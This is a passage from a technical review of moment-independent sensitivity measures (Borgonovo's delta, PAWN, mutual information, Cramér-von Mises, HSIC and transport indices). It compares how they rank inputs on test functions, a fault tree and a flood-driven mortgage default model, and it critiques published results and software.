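| Beta(2, 3) | 0.25 | 0.578 | 0.262 | 0.316 |
| Beta(5, 3) | 0.41 | 0.796 | 0.107 | 0.688 |
| Beta(7, 3) | 0.48 | 0.858 | 0.070 | 0.788 |
| Beta(9, 3) | 0.53 | 0.895 | 0.049 | 0.846 |

The half-areas average 0.66, but the paper gives delta as 0.75. *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure* (Borgonovo, 2012), a later author's copy of the paper, lists the full areas as 0.6, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.7. These match the table's half-areas when doubled and also give a delta of 0.66, so the individual areas don't explain the discrepancy.

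More seriously, no model could produce the distributions in this example. The four values are equally likely, so the unconditional density must be the average of the four conditional densities. But the conditional means are 0.40, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.75, all above the unconditional Beta(1, 3) mean of 0.25. The last two half-areas are also impossibly large. Each conditional density makes up a quarter of the unconditional one, so the two must share an area of at least 0.25 and their half-area cannot exceed 0.75.

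The example works if the four conditional distributions stay the same and their average replaces the unconditional one. The half-areas become 0.44, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.29, and delta is 0.26. The error does not affect the definition of delta, but anyone testing software against the published value of 0.75 would reject a correct program.

### The Ishigami comparison

Borgonovo then applied delta to the Ishigami function with a coefficient of 5 on sin² X₂, where most later studies use 7. Borgonovo first ran the function 1,000 times with all inputs varying and fitted a logistic density to the outputs. The first value drawn for X₁ was 1.029. The area between the logistic density and a Beta density fitted to the outputs at that value was 0.638, half of which is 0.32. Most of this area arises because the output cannot fall below 0.86 when X₁ is 1.029, but the logistic density gives such outputs a probability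 of 29%. Averaging the areas over 1,000 values of X₁ and halving the result gave a delta of 0.33.

The table shows the 2007 figures beside the exact variance-based indices, which follow from the formula of the function.

| Input | Delta (2007) | First-order (2007) | Total-order (2007) | First-order (exact) | Total-order (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
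| X₂ | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| X₃ | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 |

Borgonovo concluded that X₂ matters most to the distribution as a whole and X₁ most to the variance. The CHT measure supports the conclusion about X₂, which it also ranks first, at 0.98 compared with 0.67 for X₃ and 0.66 for X₁.

*Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (2023) offers a partial explanation for a similar disagreement between variance and entropy. It notes that the effect of X₁ is multiplied by a factor that depends on X₃ and grows quickly towards the ends of X₃'s range, rising from 1 to 10.7. Variance squares this factor, which gives great weight to the cases near the ends, while entropy takes its logarithm. Delta probably puts X₂ ahead for a related reason, because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1 however far the output moves.

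The comparison depends on the coefficient used. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) gives exact first-order indices of 0.31, 0.44 and 0 for the usual coefficient of 7, so a variance-based ranking can also put X₂ first. The 2007 paper also states that the first-order and total-order indices give the same ranking, but the exact total-order index of X₃ is slightly above that of X₂. The paper's estimates of the total-order indices are off by as much as 0.09. Its deltas came from fitted curves and samples of similar size, so their second decimal place is not very reliable. Borgonovo and colleagues later derived exact deltas for several other models but did not recompute these three.

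### The fault tree

The second application used Iman's fault-tree model, with seven inputs:

Y = X₁(X₃ + X₄)(X₅ + X₆) + X₂(X₃X₄ + X₃X₅ + X₄X₅ + X₅X₆ + X₄X₇ + X₆X₇)

The inputs are independent and lognormal. X₁ and X₂ have means of 2 and 3, and X₃ to X₇ have means of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.005 and 0.003. Each has an error factor of 2, so its 95th percentile is twice its median. X₆ ranked first by delta, and X₂ ranked first by the total-order index. X₄, X₇, X₁ and X₃ took the last four places in both rankings.

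Later analytical results provide a check on the first of these findings. Terms containing X₂ make up 75% of Y when all inputs are at their means, so raising X₂ by 1% raises Y by about 0.75%. The corresponding figures are 0.62% for X₆ and 0.55% for X₅. All the inputs are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, so log Y is approximately a sum of normal variables weighted by these percentages. Because of monotone invariance, each input has the same delta for Y as for log Y, which can be calculated with Borgonovo and colleagues' formula for sums of normal variables. The approximation appears to be good, since it reproduces the error factor of 2.4 that Borgonovo found for the output.

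| Input | Delta (2007) | Delta (approximation) | Total-order rank (2007) | Total-order index (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₆ | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.27 |
| X₅ | 0.18 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.21 |
| X₂ | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| X₄ | 0.13 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.10 |
| X₇ | 0.11 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.06 |
| X₁ | 0.11 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.04 |
| X₃ | 0.09 | 0.04 | 7 | 0.02 |

X₂ ranks first by a clear margin in the approximation, so the reported disagreement about the most important input is probably an estimation error. The 2007 deltas of the weakest inputs also seem too high, perhaps because sampling noise makes identical densities look slightly different.

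Francom and Nachtsheim provide firmer evidence that delta and Sobol indices can rank parameters differently. In their metal-deformation model, the parameters ranked second and third by Sobol index swapped places when ranked by delta. The top three parameters were also much closer in delta than in Sobol index. Francom and Nachtsheim checked their deltas against a calculation with ten million model runs and found reasonable agreement.

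Borgonovo also used the fault tree to study interactions. When the error factors rose from 2 to 6, the sum of the first-order indices fell from 94% to 57% (the exact sums are 91% and 37%), so interactions accounted for much more of the variance. The sum of the deltas fell only from 99% to 86%. Borgonovo took a sum near 100% to mean that the inputs' effects on the distribution were separable, with little coming from interactions.

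A sum of deltas near 1 is not evidence that interactions are weak, because the sum depends on the number of inputs as well as on the model. In the later analytical cases, a sum Y of equally important normal inputs has no interactions, but its deltas add up to 0.61 for two inputs, 0.92 for seven and 3.2 for a hundred. A product of lognormal inputs has strong interactions and exactly the same totals.

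### What a delta of 0.2 means

If an input has a delta of 0.2, fixing it at one value changes the probabilities of output events, and the largest of these changes averages 20 percentage points across the input's possible values. The event with the largest change may differ from one value to the next. For an event chosen in advance, such as a loss above $1 billion, the average change is at most 20 points and may be close to zero.

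Delta can also be interpreted through a guessing game. A coin toss decides whether an output comes from the unconditional distribution or from the distribution given the input's true value. A player who knows both distributions sees the output and guesses which one it came from. With a delta of 0.2, the best strategy is right 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A delta of 0.2 does not mean that the input causes 20% of the uncertainty, because deltas can add up to more than 1. In a sum of a hundred equal inputs, each input accounts for 1% of the variance but has a delta of 0.032, so the deltas add up to 3.2. Delta is also not proportional to the share of variance. With five equal inputs instead of a hundred, each input's share of the variance is 20 times larger, but its delta is only five times larger.

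Delta also does not indicate whether losses rise or fall, or by how much. If learning an input moves 20% of the probability from losses near $1 million to losses near $2 million, which were previously impossible, the total variation distance is 0.2. It would still be 0.2 if the same probability moved to losses near $1 billion instead.

Chen and Li (2024), in *A new moment-independent uncertainty importance measure based on cumulative residual entropy*, make the related criticism that delta compares distributions without measuring how uncertain either one is. An output known to within 1% and an output that ranges over a factor of 1,000 can have the same deltas. They argue that this matters when deciding where to spend money, because an input may rank first but already be known so precisely that improving it further would cost too much. Delta has to be combined with information about costs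 and the size of the uncertainty.

For some decisions, delta limits the value of information. Suppose each action's payoff depends only on the output and varies by at most $10 million. Changing the output's distribution by a total variation distance d can then change an action's expected payoff by at most $10 million × d. Learning an input with a delta of 0.2 before choosing an action can therefore improve the expected payoff by at most $2 million. This limit requires the payoff to have a finite range. If losses have no upper bound, learning an input with even a very small delta could be worth any amount.

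## PAWN and the distance between cumulative distributions

Delta depends on the output's density, which the analyst has to estimate by smoothing a finite set of model runs into a curve. The analyst also has to choose how much to smooth. With a heavy-tailed loss, an amount that suits losses near $1 million leaves a separate spike at every loss near $1 billion.

Francesca Pianosi and Thorsten Wagener avoided this problem in 2015 by comparing cumulative distributions instead, in a method called PAWN after their names. The cumulative distribution at a loss y is the probability of a loss of y or less, which can be estimated without smoothing as the fraction of runs at or below y. In their SAFE Toolbox software, PAWN's developers say that this simpler calculation distinguishes it from other moment-independent measures, and they suggest it for outputs that are highly skewed or have several peaks.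 The documentation for SALib, a Python library for sensitivity analysis, gives the mistaken reason that cumulative distribution functions are typically normally distributed, when in fact F(Y) is uniformly distributed for any continuous output Y with cumulative distribution function F.

### From one gap to an index

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions. It takes its name from a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. For an input fixed at x, it is

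KSᵢ(x) = max over y of | F_Y(y) − F_{Y|Xᵢ=x}(y) |

The PAWN index summarises these distances over the values of the input:

Tᵢ = stat over x of KSᵢ(x)

The analyst chooses whether "stat" is the mean, the median or the maximum. With any of these, the index lies between 0 and 1. It is also monotone invariant, because applying an increasing function to the output relabels the horizontal axis without changing the height of either curve.

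The choice matters most for an input that rarely affects the output. An example is the earlier loss Y = A × B, where log A is standard normal and B is 100 with probability 1% and 1 otherwise.

| Input | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary variation) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| B (rare multiplication by 100) | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.97 |

The analyst learns almost nothing from finding that B is 1, which was already 99% likely, and the median reflects only this case. The median can even be exactly zero for an input that influences the output, if the influence is confined to less than half of the cases. The maximum shows that B matters, but it depends on a single value of the input, so it is the statistic most exposed to sampling noise.

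### Tailored samples and slices

The 2015 algorithm needs model runs designed for the purpose. The analyst first runs the model with all inputs varying to estimate the unconditional distribution. For each input, the analyst then picks n values, fixes the input at each in turn, and runs the model N_c times while the other inputs vary. Each batch gives one conditional distribution and one Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. With eleven inputs, ten values each and 51 runs per value, the conditional batches alone take 5,610 runs.

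In 2018 Pianosi and Wagener published a version of PAWN that works on any random sample of N runs. It uses the sorting method of Borgonovo, Hazen and Plischke, with n slices of about N/n runs each. The analyst compares the outputs in each slice with those of either the whole sample or a random subsample the size of a slice.

Suppose 20 runs of a cyber-attack model produce these losses in millions of dollars: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, 15, 18, 22, 27, 35, 50, 80, 200 and 900. The five runs with the most attackers form one slice, and their losses are 8, 18, 35, 80 and 900.

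| Loss ($ million) | Share of all runs at or below | Share of slice at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for this slice is 0.40, and the gap is widest at $15 million. If the largest loss were $9 billion instead of $900 million, the average loss in the slice would rise from $208 million to $1.8 billion, but the distance would still be 0.40.

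A distance of 0.40 is also weak evidence that the number of attackers matters. Five runs picked at random from these 20 produce a distance at least that large 21% of the time. Estimated distances cannot be negative, so noise does not average out to zero, and an input with no influence still receives a positive score.

A slice can dilute an input's effect because it combines runs from all the input values within it, a problem that tailored samples avoid. For example, if an input pushes the loss beyond its ordinary range only when the input is in its own top 1%, fixing the input at such a value gives a distance of 0.99. With ten slices, 10% of the runs in the top slice have extreme losses, compared with 1% overall, so the distance is only 0.09. Narrower slices would dilute the effect less but contain fewer runs.

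SALib's code can miss a rare event. By default it makes ten slices, compares each with the whole sample, and reports the minimum, mean, median and maximum distance. Each slice includes its lower boundary but not its upper one, and the top boundary is the input's largest sampled value, so runs with that value belong to no slice. For a continuous input this usually discards a single run, but for B in the example above it discards every run in which B equals 100, and the software reports a maximum of about 0.01 instead of the true value of 0.97.

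### How PAWN relates to delta

Borgonovo's delta uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability over all events. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest difference over only events of the form "the loss is at most y", so it never exceeds the total variation distance. A PAWN index that takes the mean of this distance over the input values therefore never exceeds delta. In Chen and Li's fire-spread results, PAWN is above delta for three of the four inputs. Chen and Li must have used another statistic, given the input values different weights, or had considerable estimation error in one of the two measures.

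The two distances are equal when the densities cross once, as the Beta densities did, because the event whose probability changes most is then that the loss is below the crossing point. The densities typically cross once when learning an input shifts the losses up or down.

When learning an input's value only narrows or widens the output distribution, the densities cross at least twice and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is smaller than the total variation distance. In the sum of three standard normal inputs, fixing one at zero gave a total variation distance of 0.10. Half of that change occurs below the centre and half above it, and the cumulative curves meet in the middle, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is 0.05. Whenever both densities are symmetric about the same point, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is at most half the total variation distance. The mean PAWN index of the position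 size in the trading-firm example is therefore at most half its delta, although position size drives the tail.

### The top of the distribution and output sub-ranges

At a loss y, the gap between the cumulative distributions equals the change in the probability of exceeding y. Near the top of the distribution, both probabilities are usually small, so the gap is small. If learning an input's value raises the chance of a loss above $1 billion from 0.1% to 1%, such losses become ten times as likely, but the gap is only 0.009. Raising the chance of exceeding the median loss from 50% to 55% produces a gap of 0.05. Some values of an input may make an extreme loss almost certain and produce a wide gap, but those values must be rare because the conditional probabilities must average 0.1%.

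PAWN's developers list as an advantage that analysts can focus it on part of the output range, such as extreme values. The analyst still compares the full distributions but looks for the largest gap only within the chosen range:

KSᵢ(x; c) = max over y ≥ c of | F_Y(y) − F_{Y|Xᵢ=x}(y) |

In the A × B example, let c be the 99% quantile of the loss, which is about 24. The mean index of A falls from 0.74 to 0.008 and that of B from 0.019 to 0.018, so B now ranks first. If the range shrinks to the single point c, the index measures only how much an input changes the probability of a loss above c, which is a form of target sensitivity.

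The restricted index is hard to estimate because a slice of 100 runs contains on average one loss above the 99% quantile. The estimated gaps therefore change in steps of about 0.01, which is roughly the size of the values the analyst wants to compare.

### A test of PAWN's robustness

An analyst using PAWN makes several choices that could change the ranking. In *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index*, Puy, Lo Piano and Saltelli (2020) treated four of these choices as uncertain inputs and varied them together: the number of runs (200 to 2,000), the number of slices (5 to 20), the random seed that selects the unconditional sample, and the statistic (mean, median or maximum). For comparison, they computed the total-order index with the same range of runs and three estimators.

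They used four test functions with skewed outputs, expecting these to favour PAWN. For each input they collected the index values from all the settings into a distribution, then measured how far the distributions of two inputs overlapped. A large overlap suggested that an analyst might confuse the two inputs. The table gives some of their results. The Morris function has 20 inputs, of which X₁₁ to X₂₀ are inert.

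| Function and inputs compared | PAWN, any statistic | PAWN, mean or median only | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami, X₂ and X₃ | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Sobol' G, X₂ and X₃ | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Sobol' G, X₂ and the weak inputs X₄ to X₈ | 10–14% | 7–8% | 0–2% |
| Morris, X₈ to X₁₀ and the inert inputs | 18–25% | 1–8% | 0–5% |

In this version of the Ishigami function, X₂ accounts for only 0.1% of the variance, so confusing it with X₃ would be a serious error. The worst results were for the Morris function's inputs X₁ to X₆, which act through interactions. Their PAWN distributions overlapped with those of the inert inputs by 75–95%, while the overlap for the total-order index was at most 4%.

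Puy and colleagues then tried a favourable setting, with 2,500 to 4,000 runs, 15 to 20 slices and no use of the maximum as the summary statistic. The overlap disappeared for the Ishigami function, but not for the other two. In the Sobol' G function, a slightly influential input still overlapped with weaker ones by 17–28%, and in the Morris function the overlap for X₁ to X₆ remained at 35–90%.

With the maximum excluded, the number of runs accounted for up to about 60% of the variance in the PAWN index and the number of slices for about 20%. The noise described above explains much of this. The settings allow slices of 10 to 400 runs. In ordinary random samples, an inert input would have a mean distance of about one third in the smallest slices and about 0.05 in the largest.

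Two distributions can overlap heavily even if one input ranks above the other in every setting, so these overlaps are not the probability of a wrong ranking. In any real analysis, all inputs share the same runs, number of slices and statistic, and a setting that raises the index of one input tends to raise the others too. Counting how often the order reversed within a setting would have tested the ranking more directly.

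The comparison with the total-order index also mixes estimation error with a difference in what the indices measure. Like delta and the first-order index, PAWN can be close to zero for an input that acts only through interactions, and no number of runs will then distinguish that input from an inert one. The Morris result is a good reason not to rely on PAWN alone to screen out inputs, but part of it comes from what PAWN measures and would remain even with perfect estimates.

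The fourth test function illustrates a different problem. It is the ratio Y = X₁/X₂, where X₁ and X₂ follow chi-squared distributions with 10 and 13.978 degrees of freedom, respectively. Pianosi and Wagener had cited it as a success for PAWN, which ranks X₁ clearly first, as an earlier entropy-based analysis did. But both inputs have a total-order index of 0.546, so Puy and colleagues pointed out that the 55% overlap they found between the total-order estimates was expected.

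PAWN is invariant under monotone transformations, so it gives the same result for Y = X₁/X₂ as for log Y = log X₁ − log X₂. It ranks X₁ first because log X₁ accounts for 59% of the variance of log Y. But X₂ produces the most extreme outputs, since the power-law tail of Y, with a tail index of about 7, arises entirely from values of X₂ close to zero.

Puy and colleagues saw a role for moment-independent measures when outputs have long tails, and they did not recommend abandoning PAWN. They were concerned that its settings interact, so an analyst who changes them one at a time may not notice how much the result depends on them.

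### Replies and practical guidance

PAWN's developers responded on the SAFE Toolbox website that the experiments do not completely support the paper's strong conclusions. They had reviewed the manuscript and reanalysed its experiments, and they say that Puy and colleagues ignored the results and the journal accepted the paper without further revision. They published their review and code so that users could investigate for themselves. In the paper's acknowledgements, Puy and colleagues thank Pianosi and Wagener for constructive comments on earlier versions.

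Work on both sides supports some practical rules. Pianosi and Wagener suggested starting with ten slices, then trying a few more and a few fewer, but always using more than five. Comparing each slice with the whole sample, as SALib does, avoids having to choose an unconditional sample at random. The number of runs per slice matters more than the total. With ten slices of 100 runs each, an inert input has an average distance of about 0.08, and halving that distance takes four times as many runs.

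An analyst can measure this noise by adding a dummy input that is sampled like the others but never enters the model's calculations. An input that scores no higher than the dummy has no detectable influence on the output distribution, although it may still matter through interactions. Shuffling the outputs among the runs also measures the noise, because it breaks any link between inputs and output without changing the output distribution.

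### Floods and mortgage defaults

In *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades*, Valle, Kandhai and colleagues (2026) followed most of these rules and computed Sobol and PAWN indices from the same sample. They simulated mortgage holders in Limburg, a flood-prone region of the Netherlands, who default either because they cannot pay (financial default) or because they no longer want to (strategic default). Willingness to pay rises with neighbourhood condition (weight β₁) and falls with debt pressure (weight β₂).

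Valle and colleagues varied eleven parameters in 3,328 combinations and ran each combination ten times under each of five flood scenarios, for a total of 166,400 runs. They used all the combinations to calculate the Sobol indices, but only the 512 that formed a plain sample of the parameter space for PAWN. They divided those 512 into ten slices of about 51 and used the median as the statistic. To identify scores that could be due to chance, they shuffled the outputs 10,000 times, recorded the highest PAWN score across all parameters and scenarios after each shuffle, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those maxima.

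The table shows results for the share of defaults that are financial. The ranges cover the five flood scenarios.

| Parameter | Total-order index | PAWN | PAWN above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| β₁ (weight of neighbourhood condition) | 0.58–0.60 | 0.29–0.30 | yes |
| β₂ (weight of debt pressure) | 0.44–0.46 | 0.14–0.15 | no |
| δ (effect of nearby foreclosures) | 0.26–0.27 | 0.17 | yes |
| m (level of living expenses) | 0.02–0.03 | 0.18–0.21 | yes |
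| λ (share of house value lost to floods) | at most 0.01 | 0.07–0.10 | no |

Both methods ranked β₁ first, and neither detected any influence of λ. With slices of this size, an inert input would score about 0.11 on PAWN, so the values for λ are what noise alone would produce. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 5 and 20 slices, β₁ and m remained the top two inputs in the PAWN ranking.

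The disagreement over β₂ came largely from the sampling. Valle and colleagues excluded combinations in which β₂ was at least as large as β₁, because nearly all households then defaulted. This gave the two parameters a correlation of 0.36, which also affects the Sobol indices. When the researchers used only the 322 combinations with β₁ above 0.5 and β₂ below 0.5, the correlation almost vanished and the PAWN index of β₂ rose to 0.22–0.23, about the same as for several other parameters. They therefore made no claim about how β₂ ranks among those parameters.

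Valle and colleagues concluded that living expenses (m) change the shape of the distribution without contributing to its variance. In the runs with weak foreclosure effects, over 92% of defaults were strategic when β₁ exceeded β₂ by less than 0.46, and almost all were financial when the difference was largest, so many outputs lie close together near one end of the range or the other. This may explain the result, because a small change in living expenses can move an output past many of its neighbours, which opens a gap between the cumulative distributions but adds little to the variance.

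The ranking reversed for another living-expenses parameter, ε, which controls how quickly the share of income spent on living costs falls as income rises. For the number of financial defaults, ε had a total-order index of 0.18–0.20, almost entirely from interactions, but its PAWN index of 0.12 was below the threshold. PAWN showed the same weakness on the Morris function.

Valle and colleagues treated PAWN as their main diagnostic because defaults are heavy-tailed and PAWN responds to changes in the tails. That argument is weak for the share of financial defaults, which always lies between 0 and 1 and so cannot have a heavy tail. It is not much stronger for the counts, because if a parameter made the largest 1% of outcomes far worse without changing the order of the runs, its PAWN index would not change.

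## Other distances between output distributions

Delta and PAWN depend only on probabilities, not on how large the losses are. An analyst can replace their distances with many others. Some also compare only probabilities but give rare outcomes more weight, and some measure how far the losses move.

### Mutual information and f-divergences

Mutual information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the conditional and unconditional densities:

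I(Xᵢ; Y) = E[ ∫ f_{Y|Xᵢ}(y) × ln( f_{Y|Xᵢ}(y) / f_Y(y) ) dy ]

Putting the conditional density in the numerator avoids the division by zero that can occur in Park and Ahn's measure. Losses that become impossible when the input is fixed contribute zero.

Rahman (2015), in *The f-Sensitivity Index*, treats mutual information as one member of a large family of indices. Let φ be a convex function with φ(1) = 0, and let t be the ratio of the unconditional to the conditional density of Y at a given loss. The index averages φ(t) over the conditional distribution of Y and then over the input Xᵢ. It equals mutual information when φ(t) = −ln t and twice Borgonovo's delta when φ(t) = |t − 1|. Setting φ(t) = (1 − t²)/t gives a chi-square index, the average over Xᵢ of ∫ (f_{Y|Xᵢ} − f_Y)² / f_Y dy. *Generalized mutual information and their reference priors under Csizar f-divergence* (2023) applies the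 same generalisation to choosing prior distributions in Bayesian statistics.

All these indices are monotone invariant for the same reason as delta. They differ in how much weight they give to large ratios between the conditional and unconditional densities. Suppose one input affects only the chance of a loss above $1 billion, which is 0.1% overall. A tenth of its values raise that chance to 1%, and the rest lower it to zero. Another input affects only the chance of exceeding the median loss. Half of its values raise that chance to 55%, and half lower it to 45%. Neither input changes the shape of the distribution within the range above its threshold or the range below it.

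| Distance | 0.1% raised to 1% | 50% raised to 55% | Index of rare-loss input | Index of median-loss input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (delta) | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| Kullback-Leibler (mutual information) | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Chi-square | 0.081 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

At a single input value, the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square distances are larger for the tenfold rise in a rare risk than for the small change in a common one. Averaging over each input's values reverses that order, because only one value in ten raises the rare risk. The results for the two inputs are most nearly equal under chi-square. None of the figures would change if the rare loss were $1 trillion.

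Rahman argues for the family with an example in which the output is a sum of inputs that have equal variances but differently shaped distributions. The Sobol indices are the same for all the inputs, which Rahman calls unrealistic. The f-sensitivity index differs between them, but it may be higher for the wrong input in risk work. For example, if the output is the sum of a standard normal input and an input that is 9.95 with probability 1% and −0.10 otherwise, each input accounts for half of the variance. The mutual information with the output is below 0.06 for the input behind the extreme outcomes and infinite for the normal one, because once the normal input is known, the output can take only two values.

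That infinity also means mutual information has no fixed scale. Rahman shows that indices based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence have no finite maximum, unlike delta-type indices, which an analyst can therefore rescale to run from 0 to 1.

### The Cramér-von Mises index

Gamboa, Klein and Lagnoux (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis based on Cramér von Mises distance*, took the squared gap between the cumulative distributions and averaged it over the whole output range:

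Cᵢ = ∫ E[ (F_Y(t) − F_{Y|Xᵢ}(t))² ] dF_Y(t) / ∫ F_Y(t) (1 − F_Y(t)) dF_Y(t)

At each threshold t, the numerator contains the variance of the conditional probability that the loss Y is at most t. This variance is also the numerator of the first-order Sobol index for the indicator of that event. The denominator contains the variance of the indicator, and the whole denominator equals 1/6 for a single continuous output.

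The index exists for every output distribution, because it uses only probabilities. For a single output it is also monotone invariant. Fort, Klein and Lagnoux (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces*, note that a rank correlation coefficient introduced by Sourav Chatterjee converges to this index, so an ordinary random sample is enough to estimate it.

As with delta, an input with a value of zero may still act through interactions, although Gamboa and colleagues call such an input unimportant. They also define a total-order version that detects these interactions. It equals 1 for both uniform inputs in the earlier fractional-part example, where the ordinary index is zero. Delta and PAWN have no such decomposition into parts that add up to 1.

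The index is weak for risk work because its thresholds follow the output distribution. Only 1% of them fall among the worst 1% of losses, where the variance F(1 − F) is tiny. Those thresholds can supply at most 0.03% of the denominator, so they add at most 0.0003 to the index. Gamboa and colleagues note more generally that a large index indicates influence where the output has most of its probability.

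Dividing by F(1 − F) at each threshold before averaging, as the Anderson-Darling test does, would give every threshold equal weight. Gamboa and colleagues decided against this because the integral might be undefined or the estimates might become very large. For a continuous output, the integral seems to be well defined, since the ratio at each threshold is a first-order index and cannot exceed 1. But the estimates could still become very large, because the numerator and denominator are both close to zero near the top of the sample.

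### Kernel dependence measures

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) asks whether runs with similar inputs also have similar outputs. A kernel k(x, x′) scores the similarity of two input values, and another, l(y, y′), scores the similarity of two outputs. Let (X, Y), (X′, Y′) and (X″, Y″) be three independent runs, where X is the input under study:

HSIC = E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)] E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, X′) l(Y, Y″)]

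If X and Y are independent, the terms cancel and HSIC is zero. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−(y − y′)² / 2h²), HSIC is zero only if X and Y are independent. Analysts usually divide it by the square root of HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y) to get an index between 0 and 1. Da Veiga computed it for several test functions from samples of only 50 to 200 runs, along with Sobol indices and an f-divergence index.

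The bandwidth h determines which differences between losses matter. With h at $10 million, losses of $1 million and $11 million have a similarity of 0.61. Losses of $1 million and $100 million have a similarity of practically zero, and so do losses of $1 million and $10 billion. Once two losses are more than a few bandwidths apart, the size of the gap barely affects their similarity. Because the similarity is always between 0 and 1, its average is always finite, so HSIC doesn't require the losses to have finite moments.

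The earlier loss Y = A × B, where B is the rare multiplication by 100, shows the effect of this ceiling. A closely related index averages the kernel distance between the unconditional and conditional distributions. For B, this index is at most 0.02 before normalisation, and it would stay below 0.02 even if the multiplier were a million.

Lamboni (2023) built a family of kernel indices in *Kernel-based sensitivity indices for any model behavior and screening*. The family includes variance-based analysis as a special case, and was built partly because second moments may be insufficient under heavy tails. The benefit depends on the kernel. An unbounded kernel such as l(y, y′) = y × y′ responds to the size of a catastrophe, but HSIC then needs at least a finite mean.

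### Transport measures

The optimal-transport distance K between the unconditional and conditional loss distributions is the lowest total cost of moving probability mass to turn one into the other, where moving a unit of mass from y to y′ has cost c(y, y′). When c(y, y′) = |y − y′|^p, the p-th root of K is called the Wasserstein distance.

For a single loss and p of at least 1, the cheapest plan matches equal quantiles:

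K(x) = ∫ | F_Y⁻¹(u) − F_{Y|Xᵢ=x}⁻¹(u) |^p du, with u running from 0 to 1

When p = 1, K is the area between the two cumulative distributions, whereas PAWN uses the largest vertical gap between them. When p = 2, the square root of K has the same form as the numerator of the CHT measure.

In the 20 cyber-attack runs from the PAWN example, the five runs with the most attackers had losses of 8, 18, 35, 80 and 900 million dollars. The plan pairs the 8 with the four smallest of the 20 losses, the 18 with the next four, and so on until it pairs the 900 with 50, 80, 200 and 900. The average distance between paired losses is $137 million. If the largest loss were $9 billion, the average distance would be $1.35 billion, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would not change. The pairs that involve the $900 million loss account for 86% of the average distance, or 99% if the distances are squared.

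Chiani and colleagues turn the cost into an index by averaging K over the input's values and dividing by the largest value this average can take:

ιᵢ = E[K(Xᵢ)] / E[c(Y, Y′)]

The maximum occurs when the input determines the output, because each conditional distribution is then a single point and all the probability mass has to move there. The index is 0 only if the input and output are independent, and 1 only if the output is a function of that input. For the squared distance, E[c(Y, Y′)] is twice the variance of Y, where Y′ is an independent copy of Y.

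The squared-cost index also has a useful decomposition. Write μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of Y, and μₓ and σₓ for the same quantities once Xᵢ is known:

ιᵢ = ( E[(μ − μₓ)²] + E[(σ − σₓ)²] + E[Γ] ) / 2σ²

The mean part is exactly half the first-order Sobol index. The spread part responds to inputs that only widen or narrow the output distribution, which the first-order index misses. Γ measures the remaining differences in shape, such as asymmetry, and is never negative.

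If Xᵢ and Y are jointly normal, Γ is zero. A formula in *Measuring association with Wasserstein distances* (2021) then reduces the whole index to 1 − √(1 − Sᵢ), where Sᵢ is the first-order index. An input with Sᵢ = 0.20 scores 0.11. The ranking is the same as Sobol's, so the transport index adds information only when the output is not normal.

The loss A × B is far from normal, and the measures disagree about it.

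| Measure | A (ordinary variation) | B (rare multiplication by 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information | infinite | 0.05 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Transport, absolute distance | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Transport, squared distance | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Transport, squared distance, logarithm of loss | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The measures that use only probabilities rank A far above B. The absolute distance weights each outcome in proportion to how far it moves and gives the two inputs almost equal importance, which seems reasonable when the rare cases account for half of the expected loss. Squaring the distance ranks B first. B's value of 0.89 consists of a mean part of 0.18, a spread part of 0.66 and a remainder of 0.05. The corresponding parts for A are 0.01, 0.39 and 0.24. Taking logarithms reverses the order again, so the transport index depends on the scale of the output,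 as Sobol indices do.

An index that is sensitive to size requires finite moments. If the cost is the distance raised to the power p, its average is finite only if the moment of order p is finite. For a Pareto tail, this means a tail index above p. At a tail index of 1.5, the absolute-distance index (p = 1) exists but the squared-distance index (p = 2) does not. At a tail index of 1 or below, neither exists.

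Software still returns a squared-cost transport index when the variance is infinite, but the index can be too high. When one run supplies nearly all the sample variance, the index of every input rises to about 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. With 50 classes, even an input with no influence gets an index of about 0.98. First-order Sobol estimates have the opposite error.

A dummy input would expose this error. Chiani and colleagues recommend one for detecting ordinary sampling noise. They demonstrate it on a model of the spruce budworm, an insect that damages forests. The model has ten uncertain inputs and outputs the density of budworms over 150 months. They ran the model 2,000 times and divided the runs into 25 classes of 80, fewer than the 100 per class they advise.

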